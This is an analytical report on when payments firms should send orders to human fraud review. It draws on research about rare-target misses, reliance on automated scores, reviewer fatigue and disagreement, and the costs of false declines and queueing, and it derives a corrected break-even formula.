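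Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing fakes when fakes are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) tested about 2,200 people, including roughly 800 who said they checked identity documents for a living, such as bouncers, police officers and border staff. Like everyone else, the professionals missed a larger share of fakes when fakes were rare, and neither their type of job nor their reported training made a reliable difference. The researchers recruited the professionals through an online panel and relied on their own descriptions of their work.

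### Failed replications and a test in a real clinic

In some experiments, people did not miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two face-matching studies in which people detected rare and common mismatches about equally well. Davis and colleagues suggest that such studies may have used photos taken on the same day, which are easier to match. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also reports that even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

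Whether people know the odds may matter too. In their first experiment, Davis and colleagues didn't tell 769 participants how many mismatches to expect, and those of ordinary ability were more accurate, not less, when one kind of pair was rare. In a second experiment, they told 841 other people the true proportion, and the usual effect appeared. The groups also differed in ability, which could also explain the different results. But fraud analysts know roughly how common fraud is in their queue, so the second experiment is closer to their work.

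The most useful evidence for slow, expert work comes from a hospital's breast-screening service. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the service's normal workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 added cases in a single session. Half of these cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

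The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. If only the bar had shifted, and discrimination had stayed the same, this drop in false alarms would have come with a rise in misses from 12% to only about 17%. Discrimination may therefore also have been worse in the clinic. However, the 20% comes from only 50 healthy cases, and if the true rate was near 10%, the shift in the bar could explain the whole difference in misses. Prevalence was also not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew that the session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

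### Does the effect carry over to fraud review?

A fraud analyst reads a file for about 40 seconds, within the 30 to 90 seconds that Fleck and Mitroff give for a radiologist reading an X-ray. They doubted that fast, automatic responses explain radiologists' misses, and the same doubt applies to fraud analysts. But people in either job could start to require more evidence before flagging something, because that change doesn't depend on speed.

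Fraud is also more common in a review band than cancer is in screening. The Feedzai merchant's band was 15% fraudulent, but in several experiments people missed a larger share of targets even when targets were present 10% of the time. A band can also contain plenty of fraud overall but very little of one type. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Even so, an analyst who sees stolen cards every day could easily overlook a scheme she sees twice a year.

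Reviewers caught a smaller share of the fraud in the Feedzai experiment that had more of it, but the two Feedzai experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm or rule out the effect. Fraud teams should treat the effect as a plausible risk, but they shouldn't use miss rates from laboratory studies to estimate their own.

The most obvious danger is that an analyst used to a queue with 5% fraud will keep her bar at 1.75 after a new model raises the share to 15%. In the earlier table, this costs nearly $2,900 more per 1,000 orders than a bar at 1.

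Changing the case mix has the best support of the remedies that researchers have tried. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection. They also raised false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that scattering known targets through the task, again with feedback, reduced misses, though mainly for the type of target that people had practised on. Seeded cases might have the same side benefit in fraud review.

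In the 2020 experiments, Weatherford and colleagues found that feedback alone made the effect worse, perhaps because it showed people how rare mismatches were. The bursts may work because they make mismatches seem more common.

### Reliance on the model's score

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated output and discount evidence against it. In fraud review, it would lead an analyst to approve a fraudulent order because the model gave it one of the lower scores in the band. Her review then adds little protection against the model's mistakes.

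The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

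Advice from people can also cause this problem. The same 2026 paper describes another medical experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. A senior colleague's note on a case could therefore mislead an analyst just as a score could.

Other evidence suggests that the bias is weaker at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer. The three that tested experts on a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that didn't find bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. But the radiologists' results show that expertise isn't a reliable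 defence, so assuming that its analysts are immune would be risky for a payments firm.

An AI-written case summary could lead analysts to miss more fraud than a score would, because a score leaves the order data on the screen, while a summary also selects which facts they read. If the summary omits a recent change of delivery address, an analyst will notice only if she opens the underlying records, and the annotation experiment suggests that people check less when checking takes effort. This is an inference, since the experiments above tested suggested labels and ratings, not fraud summaries.

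Removing the score isn't an obvious solution, because the score may help reviewers as well as bias them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* finds that face recognition software can do both when people check for rare mismatches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two possible remedies: giving users accurate expectations of how the system performs, and designing the system to discourage mental shortcuts. For fraud analysts, the first could mean training on real cases that the model got wrong, and the second could mean a summary in which every claim links to its source record. These remedies are only possibilities, so a firm should test them on its own analysts.

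One way to test whether a model's advice misleads analysts is to have them decide before they see it and again afterward. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this design in an experiment where participants classify an aircraft, receive a recommendation that may be right or wrong, and then confirm or change their answer. In fraud review, the same procedure would show how often a bad score turns a correct decision into a mistake.

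### Time pressure and fatigue

Tired or hurried people seem to get worse at spotting impostors before they get worse at recognising genuine matches. *Understanding face matching* reports that accuracy on mismatched faces can fall during long sessions while accuracy on matching faces stays largely stable. Time pressure and lack of sleep also make people worse at detecting mismatches in particular. If people had only become more willing to call two faces a match, they would have made fewer mistakes on matching faces, so the stable accuracy suggests that they get worse at telling matches from mismatches. In fraud review, an operator who tracked only complaints from declined customers would not notice reviewers missing more fraud at the end of a long shift.

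These laboratory sessions can be more repetitive than fraud review. Alenezi et al. (2015) reproduce results from a session with 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them mismatched. A fraud file has more variety, and an analyst can pause to phone a customer.

Boredom may matter as much as tiredness. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. It attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of fraud analysts, shorter sessions and more varied work should help more than reminders to be careful.

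Giving reviewers more time is less certain to help. It should help those who are rushed, but forcing people to slow down did little to help them find rare targets, and extra time hasn't removed the shift in people's decision threshold in identity checks. In fraud review, extra time is most useful if the analyst can use it to get new evidence. Tax and colleagues say that investigators already spend much of their time gathering evidence and documenting decisions. Software that collected the records for them would leave more time for judgment without making the customer wait longer.

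They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously because most are false. They propose sending investigators fewer unfounded alerts. That is another change to the case mix, and it would also make fraud more common in the queue.

### Why reviewers disagree

Two analysts can find the same order equally suspicious and still make different decisions. Suppose both have a *d′* of 2 and feel the same suspicion about every order, but one sets her bar for declining at 1 and the other at 1.75. They will disagree on 24% of the fraudulent orders and 12% of the honest ones, or about one order in eight when 5% are fraudulent. Whenever they disagree, the analyst with the lower bar will be the one who declines the order.

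Research on face matching suggests that people commonly differ in how much evidence they need before they call two faces a mismatch. *Understanding face matching* reports that people's ability to spot mismatches is usually unrelated to their ability to recognise matches, and that some studies have found a weak negative relationship. If people differed mainly in skill, those who were better at one would also be better at the other. *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, therefore focuses on how much evidence each person requires.

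Reviewers vary in skill too. Davis and colleagues found that "super-recognisers", people in about the top 2% for ability with faces, clearly outperformed ordinary participants. After testing passport officers, White and colleagues recommended more emphasis on selecting the right staff. Papesh, in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested more than 800 notaries, who check identities before witnessing documents, and also found that checking photo ID stays difficult after years on the job.

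How two analysts disagree can help a manager choose a remedy. If one analyst nearly always declines the disputed orders, the two probably have different thresholds for declining, and an agreed policy with worked examples may bring their decisions closer together. If each declines many orders that the other approves, they are probably noticing different evidence or reading it differently, and better data or a shared checklist is more likely to help. Analysts who agree can still be wrong, because seeing the same misleading score can lead them to the same mistake.

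A second reviewer can catch some of the fraud the first one misses, but this requires another review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into the workload didn't improve detection over having two people screen each case.

### Fraudsters who learn what reviewers check

Fraud analysts, unlike radiologists, face opponents who can learn from their decisions. If orders with mismatched addresses keep being declined, a thief can ship to the cardholder's own address and intercept the parcel. Tax and colleagues call this adversarial drift, a cycle in which investigators' actions affect fraudsters, who may then change their behaviour. Similarly, in identity fraud, Alenezi et al. note that impostors increasingly use valid documents belonging to people who look like them, so a check for forged documents won't catch them.

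The thief lowers *d′* by making fraudulent orders look more like honest ones, even if the analyst doesn't change. If *d′* drops from 2 to 1 while her bar stays at 1, she catches 50% of fraudulent orders instead of 84%, and still declines 16% of honest ones. In a queue with 5% fraud, the share of orders she declines falls only from 19% to 18%, so her manager is unlikely to notice until the chargebacks arrive.

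More time won't help if the analyst spends it on checks that the thief already knows how to pass, and training based on last year's fraud may teach her exactly those checks. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a long purchase history or links between many orders, should stay useful for longer. Tax and colleagues add that a system sometimes needs to send investigators cases it is highly uncertain about. Analysts who review only familiar patterns have little chance to learn new ones.

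## What does a review cost beyond the analyst's time?

An analyst's time may be less than half of what a business spends on a review, and turning away honest customers can cost more than the review itself. In the example below, a $4 review includes $1.50 of analyst's time, and wrongly declined orders add another $2 to $5. A business can calculate the $4 from payroll records and invoices, but the lost sales are much harder to estimate because few studies have followed customers after a false decline.

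### Where the $4 goes

A shop could arrive at the $4 used so far like this:

| Item | Basis | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's working time | 3 minutes at $30 an hour, including benefits | $1.50 |
| Idle time, breaks and training | Analysts spend 75% of their paid hours reviewing | $0.50 |
| Management | 15% on top of analysts' pay | $0.30 |
| Data look-ups | Paid checks on phone numbers, addresses and devices | $0.60 |
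| Escalation | 5% of orders take a senior analyst 10 minutes, at $60 an hour | $0.50 |
| Customer contact | The service desk contacts one customer in ten, at $4 each | $0.40 |
| Quality checks | A second person repeats one review in twenty, at $4 each | $0.20 |
| Total | | $4.00 |

The amounts are invented, though the escalation row roughly follows the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. If the shop counted only the analyst's working time, it would calculate a break-even probability of 0.75% instead of 2% for a $200 order, and would send many more orders to review.

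The budget should also include audits of automatic decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* counts these audits as human reviews, along with the cases the system sends to people. A shop that reviews 210,000 of its million orders and audits 1% of the rest pays for another 7,900 reviews, or about $32,000 a year.

### The cost of one more review

The $4 is an average, and one more review can cost much less or much more. If the analysts have time to spare, the shop pays their wages anyway, so reviewing an extra order costs little beyond the $0.60 for data. If they are fully occupied, reviewing it requires overtime, another hire, or time taken from other work.

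The cost of one more review is the right figure for a decision about tonight's queue, but the average cost per review is a better guide for setting next year's review band. That band determines how many analysts the shop employs, and wages and management costs grow with the team.

Many firms can't easily hire, though. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 52% of merchants expected their spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. The cost of a review is then the value of the other work the analyst could have done in that time. *QUEST* (2021) describes a similar choice at Facebook, which had to divide its content reviewers' time between enforcing the site's rules and labelling posts to train its models.

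### Honest customers who are turned away

Merchants think they make this mistake fairly often. In the Merchant Risk Council's 2026 survey, 38% put their false-positive rate at 2% to 5%, and another 27% put it at 5% to 10%. Like the survey's other figures, these are the merchants' own estimates.

It is also unclear whether the rate is a share of all orders or of declined orders. Merchants in the same survey said they reject 5.2% of their orders on suspicion of fraud. A merchant with that rejection rate could wrongly reject 5% of all orders only if nearly every rejection were a mistake, so some respondents may have reported a share of declined orders. The figures also include declines by software, so they can't be used as a reviewer's false-decline rate.

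Each mistake costs the shop the profit on the sale, if the customer gives up, plus the profit on any later purchases it loses. The Feedzai experiment's measure, percent dollar regret, counts revenue, but a shop that declines a $200 order for headphones can still sell them to somebody else.

Suppose the shop makes 30% on each sale, or $60 on the headphones. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that a false decline has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing three more like it. The expected cost is then $30 in immediate profit and $18 in later profit, or $48 in total. They also tried other values, from a 30% chance of losing the sale with no later loss, which would cost $18, to a 60% chance of losing the sale and a 20% chance of losing business worth five times the order, which would cost $96.

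The reviewer in the first section's example rejected 38 honest orders. At $48 each, those rejections would cost the shop about $1,800, or $1.80 for each of her 1,000 reviews. The Feedzai analysts who saw the model's score made 102 false declines per 1,000 orders. At that rate, false declines would cost the shop about $4,900, which is more than the $4,000 it would spend on the reviews.

The chance of losing the sale matters a great deal here, but nobody seems to have measured it. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), a study of bank card fraud, also assumes that half of wrongly declined sales go through on a second try. The card's issuer has much less at stake in each sale than the shop does. The study puts the issuer's fee at 1.75% of the transaction, or $3.50 on the headphones. If the customer pays with another bank's card after a decline, the first bank loses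 its fee and the shop loses almost nothing.

### What customers do after a false decline

A limited search found no study that compared the later purchases of wrongly declined customers with those of similar customers who were not declined. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell fraud-prevention products.

American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports an analysis by Fiserv, a payments technology company. Among cards with two or more false declines, the number in active use fell by 20%, and monthly spending fell by 15% compared with cards that had none. But spending on the cards with repeated declines initially averaged $2,100 a month, against about $850 for cards without any. Because that spending was unusually high, it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

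Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers in India were 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. The analysis doesn't appear to separate false declines from justified ones, and a customer who has reached her credit limit may stop using the card for that reason. Both sets of figures measure loyalty to a card, so they don't show whether the customer went back to the shop.

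Surveys suggest larger effects. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Overcoming False Positives*, sponsored by the fraud-prevention company Riskified, reports that 26% of declined cardholders bought less from the merchant afterwards and 32% stopped shopping there. These figures rely on people's own accounts, which are weaker evidence than their purchases. Javelin also estimates that $118 billion in transactions are wrongly declined each year. That is the value of the attempted purchases, many of which succeeded on another card, so it isn't comparable with the $9 billion in fraud losses that American Banker compares it with.

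There are better studies of another disappointment for customers, finding an item out of stock. *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts* (Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester, 2006) tracked the purchases of 22,921 customers of a mail-order company for 13 months after an order. After adjustment for how recently, how often and how much each customer had bought before, those whose items were all out of stock later ordered about 22% less than those whose items were all available.

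That average combines very different results, depending on what the company told customers. Among customers told only that the item was out of stock, later orders fell by about 4%, which could be due to chance. Among those offered 10% off if they waited, orders fell by roughly 40%. The researchers suggest that people who buy because of a discount may give the shop less credit for the purchase. A shop considering vouchers for wrongly declined customers should therefore test their effect first.

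*Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays* finds a smaller effect at another retailer. Customers whose items shipped late placed 2.1% fewer orders over the next year, or 6.1% fewer if the delay was longer than ten days.

If false declines had similar effects, the later loss on the headphones customer would be between about $4 and $40, compared with the $18 assumed above. A false decline could do more harm than an out-of-stock message, which doesn't imply that the customer is a thief. It could also do less, because a customer whose second card works may hardly notice. A shop can use the $4 to $40 range for planning until it has its own measurements.

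### Orders that wait

A review can also lose an honest customer whom the analyst would have approved. Anderson and colleagues found that customers cancelled 4% of items that were in stock, but 22% of those with an expected delay of one to five days. The cancellation rate stayed between 18% and 23% for delays of up to 20 days, so hearing about a delay seems to have mattered more than its exact length. Customers also became less likely to keep the other items in the same order.

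These delays were much longer than most fraud reviews, and customers heard about them while ordering. If the analyst finishes before the warehouse would have packed the headphones, the buyer may never know about the review. The risk is greater for a concert ticket, a download or an instant bank transfer, which the customer expects at once.

Declined customers may also complain or appeal. If one wrongly declined customer in five does so, and each case takes ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, this adds an average of $2 to the cost of a false decline. That is small compared with the $48, but the same busy analysts often have to handle these cases.

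### Mistakes that become training data

A reviewer's mistakes can affect later orders if the shop trains its next model on her decisions. If the shop in the first section's example records all 78 of her declines as fraud, 38 of those labels are wrong. If the ten frauds she missed all return as chargebacks, the shop will have recorded 88 frauds in 1,000 orders, although there were only 50.

The error matters most at the low end of the review band. If *p* is the true probability of fraud and *f* is the false-decline rate, the share of reviewed orders that the records label as fraud is

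*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

With a false-decline rate of 4%, a group of orders with no fraud would appear to be 4% fraudulent. That is above the 2% break-even probability for a $200 order, so a model trained on these labels would keep sending such orders to review, where analysts would produce more of the same labels. This assumes that analysts are equally likely to decline any honest order. In practice they probably decline fewer of the harmless-looking ones, which would make the problem smaller.

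Fraudulent orders can also be mislabeled as legitimate. If a reviewer approves one and the cardholder never disputes the charge, the model is trained to treat similar orders as safe. If the shop stores the reviewer's verdict separately from later evidence, such as chargebacks, it can at least choose which to train on.

However, review also produces sound labels, a benefit that the simple rule leaves out. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) presents an algorithm for deciding which posts people should review when their verdicts also train the model. It balances the harm from unreviewed posts, the errors from learning only from reviewed posts, and delays in the review queue. Earlier work on the problem usually assumed that each review has a fixed cost and gives an immediate answer.

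### When the queue fills up

As a team gets close to capacity, each extra order delays many others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time,

where *b* is the share of time the team is busy and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average).

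Suppose one analyst takes an average of three minutes per order, orders arrive at random, and *v* is 1. Suppose also that each hour of waiting carries a 1% chance that the buyer cancels, and that a cancellation costs the shop $60 in profit. Waiting then costs an average of one cent a minute. The last column adds that cost to the $0.60 for data look-ups and leaves out wages, which the shop pays anyway.

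| Orders per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more order | Cost of one more review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 45 minutes | $1.05 |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | $1.32 |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 4 hours 57 minutes | $3.57 |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 19 hours 57 minutes | $12.57 |

At 19 orders an hour, each additional order waits 57 minutes and adds a total of 19 hours to the waits of other orders. Under the simple rule, the break-even probability for a $200 order would be about 0.5% at 15 orders an hour and 6.3% at 19. These figures are long-run averages, so a rush lasting only an hour would have a smaller effect.

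At 19 orders an hour, about 18 orders are waiting at any moment, and these waits cost the shop roughly $11 an hour in cancelled sales. A second analyst costs $30 an hour, so shorter waits alone wouldn't pay for one. The shop would do better to stop reviewing its least suspicious orders, unless a second analyst could also catch enough extra fraud to cover the difference.

A few very long reviews also lengthen the queue. At 16 orders an hour, the average wait would be 6 minutes if every review took exactly 3 minutes. If 95% of reviews took 2 minutes and 5% took 22, the average review would still take 3 minutes, but the average wait would rise to nearly 19 minutes. Moving long investigations to a separate team could shorten the wait for other orders.

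Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how congestion should change the decision to review. Their model concerns people who check drafts written by AI, and it gives this threshold:

risk at which checking begins = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error).

The cost of reviewer time includes the delay to everything else in the queue. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and reviewers have more to do. The risk threshold for checking a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers pass more doubtful drafts unchecked just as errors become more frequent. They also spend less time on the drafts they check. By the paper's formula, the checking time for a draft with a 50% risk falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

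A fraud team could face the same problem during a holiday rush if fraud rises with sales. If the number of analysts is fixed, raising the bar is the cheapest response, but it lets more fraud through, and that loss is part of the cost of having too few analysts. The paper's percentages come from chosen settings and aren't estimates for any real team. The model also leaves out false declines, which would be another reason to raise the bar.

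### When a review costs more than the payment

For very small payments, no level of suspicion can justify a human review. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied payments that AI agents make automatically for online services. The median payment was $0.007, and the paper assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much.

In one test, operating the fraud detector cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at $0.10 per review, the total cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments, but larger payments brought the cost below their value. With reviews at $1 each, the total cost equaled the value of the payments when the median payment was about $0.05, and fell to 30% of that value when the median was $0.50.

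That break-even point compares the cost of the whole operation with the value of all the payments, most of which nobody reviews. A $1 review of a $0.05 payment still loses money, because even if the reviewer correctly stops a fraudulent payment, the shop spends $1 to save five cents.

A review can protect more than one payment if it leads the operator to block a dishonest seller or correct a faulty agent. Srivastava and Paul therefore recommend reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing each of its payments. At the median payment size, a $1 review would have to prevent at least 143 bad payments to cover its cost.

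The test used synthetic traffic modelled on 1,068 real payments. Those came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them, so the $0.007 median may not be typical of agent payments. The payments were irreversible, so the money could not be recovered through a chargeback.

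## How does the rule change when review is imperfect?

A shop with an imperfect reviewer should review fewer low-risk orders than it would under the simple rule. For the $200 headphones, the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 5% if the reviewer catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly declines 5% of honest orders. It rises to about 11% if she performs like the Feedzai analysts who saw the model's score.

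### The corrected formula

The simple rule needs only the fraud probability *p*, the loss *L* and the review cost *c*. The corrected rule adds the detection rate *s*, the false-decline rate *f*, the cost *M* of declining an honest order, and the average cost *D* of making an honest customer wait.

| | Order is fraudulent | Order is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without review | *L* | 0 |
| Review | *c* + (1 − *s*)*L* | *c* + *fM* + *D* |

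The top row is the same as before. In the bottom row, a fraudulent order now costs the shop the review, plus the full loss if the reviewer misses the fraud, but nothing for the delay. An honest order costs the review and the delay, plus *M* if she declines it.

The rule follows in three steps.

1. Weight each cell by its probability. Approving costs *pL* on average, and reviewing costs *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(*fM* + *D*).

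2. Review when approving costs more. Subtracting *p*(1 − *s*)*L* from both sides leaves *psL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)(*fM* + *D*). The left side is the fraud that review stops, and the right side is everything the shop pays for it.

3. Collect the terms in *p*. The shop should review when

*p* > (*c* + *fM* + *D*) / (*sL* + *fM* + *D*).

With a perfect reviewer and no delay, this is *c*/*L* again.

For the headphones, we assume that *M* is $60, the whole profit on the sale, and that *D* is $0.50, or 50 minutes of waiting at one cent a minute. The $60 is within the $18 to $96 range worked out earlier. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-decline rate of 5%, the break-even probability is 7.50/143.50, or 5.2%. With the Feedzai analysts' rates, rounded to 50% and 12%, it is 11.70/107.70, or 10.9%.

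Suppose the headphones order has a fraud probability of 3%. Approving it costs $6.00 on average. Under the simple rule, the order goes to review because $6.00 is more than $4. But with the first of these reviewers, a review costs about $9.20: $4.00 for the work, $1.80 for fraud she misses, $2.91 for honest customers she declines, and $0.49 for delay. At this probability, a review would be worthwhile only if the work cost less than about $0.80.

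A shop that kept the 2% threshold would lose money by reviewing orders with scores between 2% and 5.2%. Reviewing 10,000 such orders, with scores spread evenly over that range, would leave it about $23,000 worse off than approving them all.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a shorter rule for checking data that software has read from invoices and bank statements. The rule uses a single residual error rate, the share of items still wrong after review. In the notation used here, review is worthwhile when *p* exceeds that rate plus *c*/*L*.

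A single residual rate fits fraud review badly. At a fraud probability of 3%, the first reviewer makes the wrong decision on 5.75% of orders, mostly by declining honest ones. At 30%, she gets 12.5% wrong, mostly by missing fraud. The residual rate and the average cost of a mistake therefore both change from order to order. Lonkar acknowledges that a practical model may also need to cover delays, differences in skill and errors that reviewers introduce.

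### Which input matters most

In the first example, false declines account for most of the increase in the break-even probability, because nearly all orders near the threshold are honest. Missed fraud alone raises the probability from 2% to 2.9%. Adding false declines raises it to 4.9%, and adding delay raises it to 5.2%.

A shop that hasn't measured its reviewers also needs to know how far off its answer could be. The next table changes one input at a time from the first example.

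| Input | Range tried | Break-even at the low end | Break-even at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 25% to 90% | 14.0% | 4.1% |
| False-decline rate | 2% to 20% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| Review cost | $2 to $8 | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Cost of a false decline | $18 to $96 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Delay cost | $0 to $2 | 4.9% | 6.2% |

Over these ranges, the detection rate has the largest effect on the break-even probability, and the effect grows as the rate falls. A fall from 90% to 70% raises the break-even probability by about one percentage point, but a fall from 45% to 25% raises it by six. The false-decline rate has the second-largest effect. The review cost, the easiest of the five inputs to find in the accounts, has a smaller effect than either.

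Under the simple rule, the break-even probability falls towards zero as orders get larger, and is 0.4% on a $1,000 order. The corrected rule also includes the loss from turning away an honest buyer, which grows with the size of the order. If the shop earns 30% on every sale, the first reviewer's break-even probability is 2.7% on a $1,000 order and never falls below 2.1%, however large the order. Reviewing every large order regardless of its score would therefore lose money on the safest ones.

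### Automatic decline as a third option

Besides approving or reviewing an order, the shop can decline it automatically, which costs *M* if the customer is honest and nothing if the order is fraudulent. Without any reviewers, the shop should decline when *p* is greater than *M*/(*L* + *M*), or 23% for the headphones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a cut-off of this form as its baseline and calculates how cheap a human review must be to beat it.

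With reviewers, the review band has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reviewing is cheaper than declining when

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*M* − *D* − *c*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*M* − *D*).

| Reviewer | Review from | Review up to |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, no delay | 2% | 93% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly declines 5% | 5.2% | 45% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly declines 12% | 10.9% | 32% |

Imperfect review lowers the upper limit much more than it moves the lower one. When the model is 60% sure that an order is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer can pick out the honest orders and approve them. If the reviewer misses three frauds in ten, the shop loses more on those frauds than she saves by approving honest orders, so it does better to decline all orders at that score.

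If the two limits meet, no order of that size is worth reviewing at any score. Review can pay at some score only if

*s* − *f* > *c*/*L* + (*c* + *D*)/*M*.

The left side is the share of fraudulent orders the reviewer declines minus the share of honest orders the reviewer declines. Someone who declined orders at random would have a gap of zero. For the headphones, the gap must be more than 9.5 percentage points, and both imperfect reviewers are well above that, at 65 and 38 points. Those gaps may not be large enough for smaller orders. If the shop's profit is always 30% of the price, the first reviewer is worth using only on orders above about $29, and the second only on orders above $50.

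An experiment on river temperatures shows what can happen without a sensible automatic alternative. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They set the cost of a human review at one unit, a false alarm at three and a missed warm day at 100. Their rule compares the expected cost of accepting the model's answer with the expected cost of asking a person, including the cost of the person's mistakes.

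With a perfect reviewer, the policy cost 0.567 units a day. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, it cost 1.994 if the rule ignored her mistakes and 1.563 if it allowed for them. Moving the model's own cut-off to reflect the costs, with no reviews, cost 0.596. Even when the rule allowed for the reviewer's mistakes, the policy cost more than twice as much as using the adjusted cut-off alone.

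The likely reason is that the rule could only accept the model's answer, which used a 50% cut-off, or ask the reviewer. It could not declare a day too warm at a probability of 5%, although doing so has a lower expected cost than not declaring it when a miss costs 33 times as much as a false alarm. Even the 70% reviewer reduced costs compared with the model's unadjusted answers, which cost about 2.6 units a day by the paper's figures. Whether review raises costs depends on the automatic policy it replaces, so a payments firm should compare review with its best automatic policy, including automatic declines.

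### When there are too many orders to review

If analysts can't review every order in the review band, they should start with those where a review saves the most money. The expected saving is the cost of the cheaper automatic choice minus the full expected cost of review. Ranking by fraud score gives a different sequence, because the score doesn't reflect the amount at stake or how much a person can improve the decision.

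The table below uses the first reviewer, a 30% profit on each sale and the same costs per review as before.

| Fraud score | Order | Cheaper automatic choice | Its expected cost | Expected cost of review | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 | Decline | $10.80 | $12.04 | −$1.24 |
| 20% | $200 | Approve | $40.00 | $18.80 | $21.20 |
| 12% | $100 | Approve | $12.00 | $9.36 | $2.64 |
| 6% | $1,000 | Approve | $60.00 | $36.57 | $23.43 |

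If an analyst has time for two reviews and picks the orders with the highest fraud scores, she reviews the first and second and saves the shop $19.96. If she picks the orders where review saves the most, she reviews the second and fourth and saves $44.63. She shouldn't review the first order at all, even though it has the highest score.

Yu and colleagues prove that the best way to use a fixed number of reviews is to rank cases by expected saving and stop when that saving reaches zero. Each extra review then saves no more than the one before. They assume that reviewing one case doesn't affect the result of another. Muric and Minton's preference for scores near 50% doesn't apply here, because it counts a $20 mistake as much as a $1,000 one.

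Public agencies also have to deal with imperfect review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on applications for food assistance in the United States. The risk model ranks applications by the probability that the payment is wrong by more than $56, so a small error can rank above a large one that is slightly less likely. The simulation assumes that an ordinary check corrects 50% of the errors it covers, but that a reviewer corrects 80% of the specific errors flagged by an AI system. A fraud team that found a similar difference should review flagged orders before others with the same score and amount, because reviewing them would stop more fraud.

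Lonkar allows the limit on review to be either a share of cases or a number of reviewer hours. When the limit is in hours, longer reviews use up more of it, so a shop should rank orders by saving per minute of review. This keeps one long investigation from crowding out several quick and useful checks.

Orders also arrive one at a time, so a shop can't rank a whole day's orders before choosing which to review. It can instead set a minimum saving. If it has room only for reviews that save at least $9 beyond their $4 cost, the review cost in the formula becomes $13, which raises the break-even probability for the headphones from 5.2% to 11.5%.

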